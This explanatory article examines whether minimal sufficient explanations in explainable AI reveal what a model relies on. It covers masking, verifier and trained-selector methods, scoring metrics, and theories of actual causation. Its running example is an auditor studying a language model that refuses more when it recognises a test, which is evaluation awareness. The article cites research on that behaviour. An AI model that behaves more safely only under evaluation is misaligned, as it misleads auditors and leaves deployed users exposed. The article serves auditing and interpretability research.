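# Do minimal sufficient explanations show what a model relies on?

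## What minimal sufficient explanations are and what they are taken to show

A minimal sufficient explanation is a part of a model's input that is enough to fix the model's output, but would no longer be enough if anything were removed from it. Researchers in explainable AI also call it a sufficient reason, an abductive explanation or, with a term from logic, a prime-implicant explanation. Many people take such an explanation to show what the model used to reach a decision, and often also what it did not use. Both readings need an argument, because the definition concerns only what keeps the output fixed.

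Suppose a language model refuses a request (Y) if the request looks harmful to it (A) or looks like a test (D), so that Y = A or D. The model refuses a request that has both features. An auditor runs an explainer, a program that searches for a minimal sufficient explanation, and it returns {A}. The auditor concludes that the model refused because the request looked harmful, and that the model does not use signs of testing.

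Whether that is right matters because the auditor wants to know what the model will do after release, when requests no longer look like tests. The model will fail to recognize some harmful requests as harmful. D still makes it refuse these requests on a test, but it will answer them in deployment.

| | On a test (D = 1) | In deployment (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the harm (A = 1) | refuses | refuses |
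| Model misses the harm (A = 0) | refuses | complies |

An auditor who sees only the test column records a refusal every time, and so overstates the model's safety by the number of requests in the bottom row.

Real models show something similar, called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that its input comes from a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes the same danger of caution that appears only under test, though it treats the link between awareness and refusal as a correlation. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tested the link by intervention in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). In QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, they looked for neurons whose activity differs between sentences of reasoning that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, then held the selected neurons at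 their average level from the other sentences. The model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused less, even in runs whose reasoning never mentioned a test, and the written mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop disappeared when the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly pushes towards refusal. So the link exists, but D is less clear-cut in a real network than a variable that is either on or off.

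### Sufficient sets and minimal sets

Here, a model is a function f from inputs to outputs. An input x consists of features, such as the entries in a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. The output may be a class label, a score or a decision such as refusal. Treating A and D as features is a simplification. No single word means "this is a test", so in practice each would be a pattern over many words or a state inside the network.

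Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definition. A set S of features is sufficient for the output at x if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z.

In other words, S is sufficient if the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values from the actual input and the other features take their values from any input. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) write in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that the decision "will stick even if" the other characteristics were different. In the running example, when A is held at 1, the model refuses whether D is 0 or 1, so {A} is sufficient. By the same check, {D} is sufficient. The set {A, D} is also sufficient, but it would remain so with either feature removed. The empty set is not sufficient, because the model answers a request with neither feature.

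The condition "for every possible input z" is a strict rule for replacing features, and many practical methods use a looser one. They mask a feature by replacing it with a stand-in value meant to remove its information. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, mostly use the feature's average over the data as the stand-in, and count a set as sufficient if the model's score stays above a chosen threshold when they mask every other feature. This tests only one replacement, and the stand-in can fail to remove the information. For example, if every request in an audit is a test, the average of D is 1, so masking D with its average leaves D unchanged.

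The rule can also determine whether a sufficient explanation exists. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "great" in a favourable film review. If the rest of the review is deleted, "great" still reads as praise, so the word is sufficient. It is not sufficient if the review may be replaced with any text containing "great", because that text could be "not great". This problem cannot arise with a fixed list of features, since the whole input is always a sufficient set. It is common with text, molecules and proteins, where one input can be part of another. Nine of the ten datasets the paper examined contain at least one example that is part of another example with a different label.

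A sufficient set is minimal if nothing can be removed from it without losing sufficiency. It need not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the model refuses a request if it looks harmful, or if it both names a known benchmark and follows that benchmark's format. For a request that does all three, {harmful} is a minimal sufficient set with one member. The pair {benchmark name, benchmark format} is also minimal, since neither feature is sufficient alone, but it has two members. Most algorithms are guaranteed to find a minimal set but not the smallest one, which is usually much harder to find.

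The same ideas apply to components inside a network. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). Ablating a component is like masking a feature. It replaces the component's activity with zero, an average or its activity on another input. A circuit is a set of components, with their connections, that researchers say carries out one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" as a working term whose meaning depends on how the circuit was found, and notes that the choice of ablation may change which circuit is found.

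Minimality is also harder to check for circuits than for input features. Under the strict rule, a sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. As Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, this check works because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient, so a circuit can pass the same check without being minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a toy network in which one component already produces the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, but removing the cancelling pair together leaves it right.

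### Why people want them

A good argument for such explanations is that, under the strict rule, every input that shares a sufficient set is guaranteed the same output. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Susan passed and has high grades, but has never worked or applied before. Her only minimal sufficient set is the exam together with the grades. The college can therefore tell her that nothing else in her file could have changed the result, which she couldn't conclude from a list of importance scores.

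The set should also be small, because the whole application is a sufficient set and returning it would explain nothing. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which people predicted a model's behaviour better from explanations of this kind than from scores that spread credit across all features. They also cite a widely held principle that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. Short explanations can help build general rules too. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, did this for a simple network that classifies linked items, such as papers in a citation graph. They computed a minimal sufficient set for each item and derived the rules from these sets, which gave up to 83.8% fewer rules than a rival method.

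### Two claims drawn from one explanation

An explanation S can be taken to support a positive claim, that the model used S, and a negative claim, that the model did not use anything outside S. In the example, the positive claim is that the model used the apparent harm, and the negative claim is that it did not use signs of testing. Either claim could be true without the other, and a safety auditor mostly needs the negative one.

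Several papers claim that minimal sufficient explanations show what a model relies on. Carter and colleagues write that their explanations point to "the relevant information" a model "uses to arrive at a decision". Cavalcante and Rocha say that the minimality condition "identifies the inputs the model actually relies on". A real argument supports this claim. Suppose S is a minimal sufficient explanation for input x and contains feature i. Without i the set is no longer sufficient, so some input agrees with x on the rest of S but gets a different output. If we change feature i in that input to its value in x, the output must match x's again, because S is sufficient. The inputs before and after this change differ only in i, so the model's output depends on i somewhere. Darwiche and Hirth use this reasoning to show that if any sufficient reason contains a protected feature, such as gender, the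 classifier is capable of making a biased decision. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) proves a related result for one type of network: every input named in such an explanation has a non-zero connection to the hidden layer. The paper finds no comparable guarantee for SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's contribution.

The argument establishes that a minimal sufficient set contains no feature that the model ignores on every input. But the input on which feature i makes the difference may not be the one being explained. For A, that input is a request that does not look like a test, whereas the auditor's request did look like one.

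The negative claim tends to come from the word "irrelevant". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shrinks an explanation by discarding "irrelevant features", meaning features that can vary within a set range without changing the output while the remaining features are held fixed. A reader can easily take the word to mean that the model did not use those features. Weinbauer and colleagues use almost the same classifier as the running example, "A or B", and observe that an explainer might return A when A is present and B is absent. If B were present too, {A} would still be a correct answer, so the explanation can be the same whether B played no part in the outcome or may have played one. In the auditor's case, an explainer that returned {D} would have been equally correct, and the auditor would have reported the reverse.

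Some researchers conclude less from a single explanation. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason, as in Susan's case.

### Who acts on these claims

Developers use minimal sufficient explanations for debugging. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues found that image classifiers with high benchmark scores keep their accuracy even when nothing meaningful to a person remains in the picture. In *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets*, Carter, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether models that sort proteins into families rely on biology or on quirks of how and when people collected the data. Debugging depends mainly on the positive claim that the subset is enough for the model's answer. If a meaningless patch of an image is enough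 for a confident answer, the developer has found a fault, whatever else the model may have used.

United States law requires lenders to make both claims when they turn down an applicant, in a notice of the principal reasons. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the reasons must describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the notice may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The rules are partly meant to discourage discrimination, which they can't do if a lender can list something innocuous when a protected characteristic decided the case. The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still applies. The bank procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine selects reasons by contribution scores, not by minimal sufficient sets,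 but an applicant will draw the same two conclusions from the notice.

Auditors rely most on the negative claim. In fairness audits, they check whether a model relies on a protected attribute, and the answer can depend on which explanation they choose. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that, when features are strongly correlated, two auditors who use SHAP on models that differ only in their random starting point may reach opposite conclusions. In safety audits, the feature of concern is often evaluation awareness. In the system card (the published record of a model's testing) for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test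 without mentioning it. Auditors who cannot rely on what a model writes therefore have reason to look for an explanation that could rule out evaluation awareness.

### What "relies on" might mean

Whether a minimal sufficient explanation shows what a model relies on depends largely on what the auditor means by "use" or "rely on". In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant: the model's output may never vary with it, it may carry no statistical information about the outcome, predictions may be no worse without it, or changing it may have no causal effect. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses but not in another. Shanklin and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in explanations that select a set of features. Such an explanation can mean that the output depends on those features or only that they are enough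 to support it.

In the running example, whether the model relies on D depends on which requests are considered. Across all possible requests it does, because it refuses a harmless-looking request that looks like a test and answers one that does not. On the auditor's own request, removing D alone does not change the refusal, so by that standard the model did not rely on D. But removing A alone does not change it either, so by the same standard the model did not rely on A, the one feature the explainer identified. Theories of actual causation address the remaining question of what caused this particular refusal, given that both features were present and each was enough alone.

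## How minimal sufficient sets are found and scored

An explainer returns {A} after checking that the model still refuses when other values replace everything except A. The three main ways to find such sets are to mask features in turn and watch the model's score, to prove that no replacement could change the output, and to train a second network to pick out the features. These methods differ in speed and in what they put in place of the missing features, and the choice of replacement alone can change which set the explainer returns.

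### How the replacement rule changes the answer

An example model has three features, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. It computes the score 3a + 2b − 2c and outputs "yes" if the score is at least 2. The input to explain is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, which scores 5.

Suppose masking a feature sets it to 0. Then feature a alone scores 3 and feature b alone scores 2, while the fully masked input scores 0. The minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b}. Feature c cannot appear in a minimal sufficient set because it is already 0, so masking it changes nothing.

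Now let the other features take any values. With only a fixed, b could be 0 and c could be 1, which scores 1, so {a} is no longer sufficient. {b} fails too, because a = 0 and c = 1 would bring the score down to 0. Any two features are enough, though. The lowest possible score is 3 with a and b fixed, 3 with a and c fixed, and 2 with b and c fixed. The minimal sets are now {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, and c belongs to two of them. Other rules give other answers for the same model and the same input:

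| What replaces the other features | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0 | {a}, {b} |
| Their averages, if each average is 0.5 | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Random values (0 or 1 with equal chance), where at least 75% of draws must keep the output | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Any values | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Any values, but at most one feature may differ from the input | the empty set |

The empty explanation in the last row is correct. Changing any single feature leaves the score at 2 or more, so under that rule no feature needs to stay fixed. This doesn't mean that the model ignores its input.

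An auditor investigating signs of testing (D) most needs to know whether the replacement ever removes D. If it never does, the search cannot show what the model does without D.

### Masking features one at a time

The sufficient input subsets method (SIS), which Carter and colleagues introduced in *What made you do this?*, needs only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. It has three routines:

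- BackSelect starts from the full input. At each step it tries masking each remaining feature, then masks for good the one whose loss leaves the score highest. It continues until it has masked everything, and records the order.
- FindSIS goes back through that order. It restores the feature that BackSelect masked last, then the one before, and stops when the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are a sufficient set.
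- SIScollection masks this set and runs the other two routines on what is left. It stops when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold.

In the example with zero masking, BackSelect masks c, then b, then a. FindSIS restores a, which scores 3, and returns {a}. With a masked, b and c together still score 2, so SIScollection searches again and finds {b}. Only c is left, and it scores 0, so the search ends.

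BackSelect doesn't stop when the score first falls below the threshold, because the score can rise back above it as more features are removed. Starting from the full input and removing features also helps find those that matter only in combination, which a search that adds features one at a time could miss. Carter and colleagues prefer masking with the average to masking with zeros because zeros changed predictions more in their tests. They prefer it to random draws because it takes less computation and gives the same answer every time.

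Finding k sets among p features takes on the order of p²k runs of the model. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the first set takes about 300,000 runs, although many of them can happen in parallel.

Carter and colleagues prove that every set in the collection stops being sufficient if it loses any one feature (Proposition 1). If a set had been sufficient without the last feature FindSIS restored, FindSIS would have stopped earlier. Removing any other feature would have left an even lower score, which is why BackSelect masked that one before the others in the set. But the sets are only approximately minimal. Under a fixed mask, adding a feature can lower the score, so a set may stay sufficient after losing two features together even if losing either one alone would make it insufficient, a problem that also arose with circuits.

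By Proposition 2, masking all the sets in the collection together brings the score below the threshold, provided the sets do not cover the whole input. Carter and colleagues infer that the values responsible for the decision must lie somewhere in the collection. They also show that SIScollection returns every group of features when the model's score is the highest of several scores, each based on a separate group that is enough by itself to reach the threshold. For Y = A or D, it would return both {A} and {D}, so the auditor would not have concluded that D was unused.

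That result depends on the mask turning D off. If an audit contains only tests, masking with the average leaves D on, so the model refuses even the fully masked request. SIS then returns no set, because Carter and colleagues treat the model's decision on an average input as a default that needs no explanation. The sets in a collection also cannot overlap, so a collection can omit features that belong to other minimal sets.

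There is some evidence that SIS finds features that matter. Carter and colleagues applied it to 422 networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know many of the binding patterns, and the SIS sets matched them more closely than sets from rival methods did.

### Proving that no replacement matters

An abductive explanation meets the strict condition from the previous section, f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z. A masking method tests only one z, and testing them all is usually impossible because even 50 yes-or-no features outside S have more than a quadrillion combinations. Researchers therefore use a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given range produces a given output.

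In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate a simple verifier with a toy network that has three inputs. They fix two inputs, let the third vary between 0 and 1, and work out layer by layer the range of values each neuron could take. The predicted class scores between 46 and 55, and the other class scores between 15 and 22. The ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

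The usual way to find a minimal set is greedy deletion, which starts with all the features and goes through them once. The search drops a feature if the verifier finds that the current set would still be sufficient without it, and otherwise keeps it. One pass is enough because a feature that was needed when the set was larger is still needed after others are dropped. The result depends on the order in which the features are tried. In the example, the search drops the first feature it tries and keeps the other two, so it returns {b, c} if it starts with a, and {a, b} if it starts with c.

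Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues review results showing that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For neural networks, it may take exponentially many runs of the verifier, and each run solves an NP-hard problem. If the output only has to stay the same with high probability, fixing one more feature can lower that probability, and finding even a minimal set becomes NP-hard for decision trees.

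Much of the work on neural networks restricts z to a small region around x, for example by letting each pixel change only slightly. This makes proofs feasible and keeps the sets from becoming uselessly large. But if x is a test request, the guarantee doesn't cover deployment requests that look quite different from it.

Bassan and colleagues (2025) sped up greedy deletion within such a region by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network is smaller and gives wider ranges, and any set that is provably sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the ranges overlap, the proof fails, and the program splits some merged neurons and tries again. The table gives the average time per image and the share of SIS sets that were provably sufficient within the region.

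| Images | Standard deletion | With merged neurons | SIS sets provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s | 22% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 6% |

The last column shows that a set can pass with one particular replacement and fail when many other pixels each shift a little. This isn't a malfunction in SIS, since FindSIS checks every set against its own mask. But an auditor with an SIS set can't give the kind of assurance that the college gave Susan, that nothing else in her file could have changed the result. The provable sets are also large. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the faster method kept 204 of the 784 pixels in a digit on average, and the standard method kept 409.

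Progress in 2026 came from networks with a simpler structure. A neural additive model computes a separate score for each feature and adds the scores, much as 3a + 2b − 2c does. In that example, the score can fall by 3 before the output changes. Freeing a can lower the score by 3, and freeing b or c can lower it by 2, so any one feature can vary but no two can. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm uses a verifier to bound how much each feature could lower the score, sorts the features by that amount, and uses a binary search to find how many it can free. It is guaranteed to find a smallest set, and after sorting it needs only a few more runs of the verifier, even when there are many features.

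Finding a smallest set becomes hard again once features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, November 2026) proved that the search is as hard as for general networks even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. The search becomes manageable if the interactions split the features into small separate groups. For models of this kind trained on a home-equity credit dataset, the smallest sets contained 21% of the features on average, while ordinary greedy deletion returned 55%. A long explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model needed all those features.

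The main experiments in this line of work use small image classifiers and tables of data. Bassan and colleagues (2025) say the main constraint is the limited range of models that verifiers can handle. For a large language model, an auditor has to use masking or a trained selector instead.

### Training a network to choose

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the trained selector in 2016. One network, the selector, receives the whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and produces the answer. The researchers trained the two networks together for accuracy, with penalties for long or scattered rationales. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single step, with no search.

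Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the main attraction of this design as "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This would build the auditor's negative claim into the model, but the guarantee holds only for the predictor. The selector processes every word, so its choice of words can carry information about the ones it leaves out.

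In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and a predictor on handwritten digits and let the selector pick only one pixel per image. The predictor still identified the right digit 96% of the time. The pixel's position can serve as a code for the digit, with one position for a 3 and another for a 7, even though a single pixel cannot show which digit is in the picture. They also proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature.

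In the auditor's case, a selector could detect signs of testing and pick the first word of the request as a signal to refuse. The explanation would then be a word such as "please", and it would leave out D even though D determined the outcome.

Jethani and colleagues proved a similar result about features that determine which other features matter. Their example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means a heart scan is the best guide, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose a scan, and the predictor can infer the level from which scan it receives. Troponin then never appears in an explanation, although it matters for every patient. A model with one policy for tests and another for deployment would use D in the same way, so this flaw would hide the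 feature the auditor is looking for.

To fix this, they train a separate predictor on randomly chosen subsets. A random choice carries no information about the answer, so this predictor can't learn to infer the answer from which subset was chosen. They can then use it to score the selector's explanations, or to replace the original predictor while training the selector.

Later work suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a selector that picked 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews managed only about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments therefore held little information about the rating. The first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, so part of its success was probably memorisation. But when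 a selector and a predictor train together, the selector can reinforce such accidental patterns. In one example, which Liu and colleagues chose because it was especially clear, the rationale for a positive review was a single full stop. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) addresses the same failures in selectors built on pre-trained language models. One earlier fix it lists is a third network that predicts the answer from the words the selector left out.

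### When meaningless pixels are enough

The best-known SIS finding comes from a 2021 study of overinterpretation in image classifiers. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 photo that BackSelect had masked last, and set the rest to the average value. One classifier had 92.5% accuracy on both the full photos and these reduced photos. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Four people classified 19% of the reduced photos correctly, compared with about 94% for people who see full photos. In ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object, such as in the sky for a traffic light or in the bamboo for a giant panda.

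These results show that the pixels are enough for the classifier when the rest of the picture is blank. It is less clear whether the classifier relied on them in the full photo. A second search program found different sufficient pixels in the same kind of photo, and for one network the pixels clustered along the bottom border only because of how BackSelect broke ties. A nearly blank photo is also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and Jethani and colleagues warn that a model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles normal ones.

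To address the objection that these pixels are only a quirk of an overconfident model, Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers from scratch on the reduced photos. The new classifiers reached about the same accuracy on reduced photos they had not seen, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns from the dataset. The work on trained selectors suggests another explanation. The original classifier had processed the whole photo before BackSelect chose the pixels, so the choice of pixels may reveal that classifier's answer, and a new classifier could learn to infer that answer from which pixels were kept. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to a similar retraining test.

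A network with the same design as the original, but trained from a different random start, classified only 26% of the reduced photos correctly, compared with 95% for the original. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that a network could learn many different patterns. One would also expect this result if the chosen pixels worked partly as a code that only a retrained network has had the chance to learn.

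The provably sufficient sets that Bassan and colleagues published in 2025 suggest that the SIS sets were so small partly because of the mask. The SIS sets covered less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 photo, or about 50 pixels. The provable sets averaged 308 pixels on photos from the same dataset, even though the other pixels could vary only within a small region. The comparison is rough because Bassan and colleagues studied different networks and stopped each search after 1,000 seconds.

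### Scoring an explanation

Masking can also be used to score an explanation, whatever method produced it. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used scores in 2020. Let s(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, and let R be the explanation. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the model loses little confidence when only R is left. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the model loses a lot of confidence when R is gone. For the request that both looks harmful and looks like a test, suppose the model refuses with probability 1 if A or D is present and with probability 0 otherwise:

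| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| {D} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| {A, D} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

So {A} gets the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score. This happens because removing R leaves all the other features, so the comprehensiveness of R is the sufficiency score of those features. A bad comprehensiveness score means that the other features would have been enough without R.

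This check takes one more run of the model, with A removed and everything else left in place. It would have shown the auditor that something outside the explanation could also produce the refusal. But a good score would not have shown that the model doesn't rely on D. Suppose the model refuses if A is present or if D and a further feature E are both present, and the request has A and D but not E. Then {A} gets the best possible score on both measures, even though D determines whether the model refuses requests that have E but not A.

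The two scores can also conflict over which of two explanations is better. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved this with a model that has four features and gives the full input a score of 20:

| Explanation | Score with only these kept | Score with these removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
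| {2, 3} | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| {3, 4} | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

{2, 3} does better than {3, 4} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict does not come from features that cancel each other out. A third criterion checks how well importance scores predict the effect of changing one feature at a time. It favours features 1 and 2, the worst pair in the table on both other measures. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion partly decides which explanation scores best, and that people should justify their choice by what they need the explanation for.

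One response is to require a set to be both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set necessary if removing it brings the output close to the model's average output, and notes that a sufficient set can fail this test when features outside it also matter. The paper proposes searching for a small set that does well on a weighted mix of the two properties. For the auditor's request, only {A, D} does well on both. A search for minimal sufficient sets will never return {A, D}, because A and D are each sufficient alone.

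## What counts as a cause when several causes are each enough

A request that looks harmful and also looks like a test raises an old problem in the philosophy of causation. The problem is how to decide which of two events caused an outcome when both happened and either would have been enough. Philosophers and legal scholars have studied it through stories about rocks, fires and poison. These stories make good test cases for a theory because most people have firm views about what caused what in them.

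The problem concerns actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation. It can be false even though smoking causes lung cancer in general, because David's cancer may have come from asbestos. Legal cases often depend on such claims, but Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls a good definition of actual causation notoriously difficult to find.

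### The but-for test

On the simplest definition, C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, and most modern definitions derive from one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives the example of a drunk driver with faulty brakes who has an accident in the rain. Under the but-for test, the faulty brakes caused the accident if it would not have happened with working brakes.

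Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. Billy's throw fails for the same reason, so by that test neither throw caused the bottle to shatter.

Lewis did not think this refuted his theory. He held that we know by common sense only that the two throws have an equal claim to be causes, and that we may use whichever theory does best on other cases to decide whether both are causes or neither is. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, cite several philosophers who disagree. Among them are Paul and Hall, who find it "perfectly puzzling" to say that neither throw is a cause. A defender of the test could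 answer that the two throws, taken as one event, caused the shattering. Andreas and Günther object that this leaves open whether Suzy's own throw did. She could truthfully tell a court that her throw made no difference, and so could Billy, although both should be held responsible for the damage.

The test does worse in cases of preemption, such as when Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw again fails the test. It is hard to defend the test here by replying that common sense gives no clear answer, because nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

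Lewis's own theory was more subtle than the but-for test. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event after C would not have happened without the one before it. This correctly makes Suzy's throw a cause if her rock knocks Billy's off course in mid-air. Without her throw, her rock would not have hit the bottle, and without that hit the bottle would have survived, because Billy's rock was already off course. But the theory fails to count her throw as a cause if Billy's rock is just a moment behind, because the last step no longer passes the test: the bottle would have shattered even if her rock had missed.

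### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Another approach starts from what was enough for the outcome. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed such a definition in 1965, using the example of a short circuit that sets fire to a house. The short circuit was not enough by itself, but it was enough together with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby. Those other conditions would not have started the fire without the short circuit. The whole set was enough for the fire but not necessary, because the fire could have started in another way. Mackie therefore called a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

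Legal scholars developed a similar idea. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described it first, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars regard Wright's version as an improvement on the earlier one. As Halpern states the test, A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events such that

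- every event in S actually occurred, and A is one of them
- S is sufficient for B
- S without A is not sufficient for B.

The NESS test handles overdetermination. Let S contain only Suzy's throw, and take for granted background facts such as the strength of the glass. Her throw was enough to shatter the bottle, and S is empty without it, so her throw is a cause. The same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause. The but-for test removes Suzy's throw from the whole situation, where Billy's throw remains, whereas the NESS test removes it only from S.

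Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies when Billy's rock arrives late. His accurate throw guarantees that the bottle breaks, whether his rock breaks it or another gets there first. So {Billy throws} is sufficient, the empty set is not, and his late throw counts as a cause.

Wright discussed a case like this. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright answered that the poison is a cause only if Victoria drank the tea and was alive when the poison took effect. She was not alive, so the set of conditions that includes the poisoning was incomplete.

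Halpern finds this reply inadequate because the poisoning and the drinking are already sufficient for her death without the extra condition. Either Victoria is alive when the poison takes effect, and it kills her, or she is dead already. Wright's condition makes sense only if "sufficient" means sufficient to kill her by poison, but the test does not define the word. It is also unclear how many possibilities S would have to rule out, such as immunity to the poison or someone giving Victoria an antidote.

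Halpern suggests a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which S must remain sufficient when we hold fixed any other actual facts. In the late-throw case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, his throw no longer guarantees a broken bottle, so it is not sufficient in this stricter sense. Suzy's throw remains sufficient whichever actual facts we hold fixed. To use this idea, we need a precise way to hold some facts fixed while changing others.

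### Structural equations and interventions

A structural-equation model describes a situation with variables, and with equations that show how some variables depend on others. For the bottle, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- ST and BT: Suzy throws, Billy throws
- SH and BH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle, Billy's rock hits the intact bottle
- BS: the bottle shatters.

The background of the story sets ST and BT, which are both 1. The other variables follow from these equations:

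| | Rocks hit together | Suzy's rock hits first |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's hit | SH = ST | SH = ST |
| Billy's hit | BH = BT | BH = BT and not SH |
| Shattering | BS = SH or BH | BS = SH or BH |
| Actual values | SH = 1, BH = 1, BS = 1 | SH = 1, BH = 0, BS = 1 |

The two stories differ only in the equation for Billy's hit. In each equation, the values on the right produce the value on the left, and not the other way around.

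An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations in place. For example, if Suzy's rock hits first and we set ST to 0, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1 because nothing now stops Billy's rock, and BS stays at 1. This calculation is the but-for test. Setting BS to 0 would change none of the other variables, because they don't depend on it. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) explains that this stops us from reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes.

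We can also intervene on several variables at once, even if the combination would never arise on its own. For example, setting ST to 0 and holding BH at 0 describes a world where Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still does not hit.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define actual causation in 2001. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In this latest version, usually known as the modified definition, X stands for one or more variables and x for their actual values. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

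- AC1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not happen if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values.
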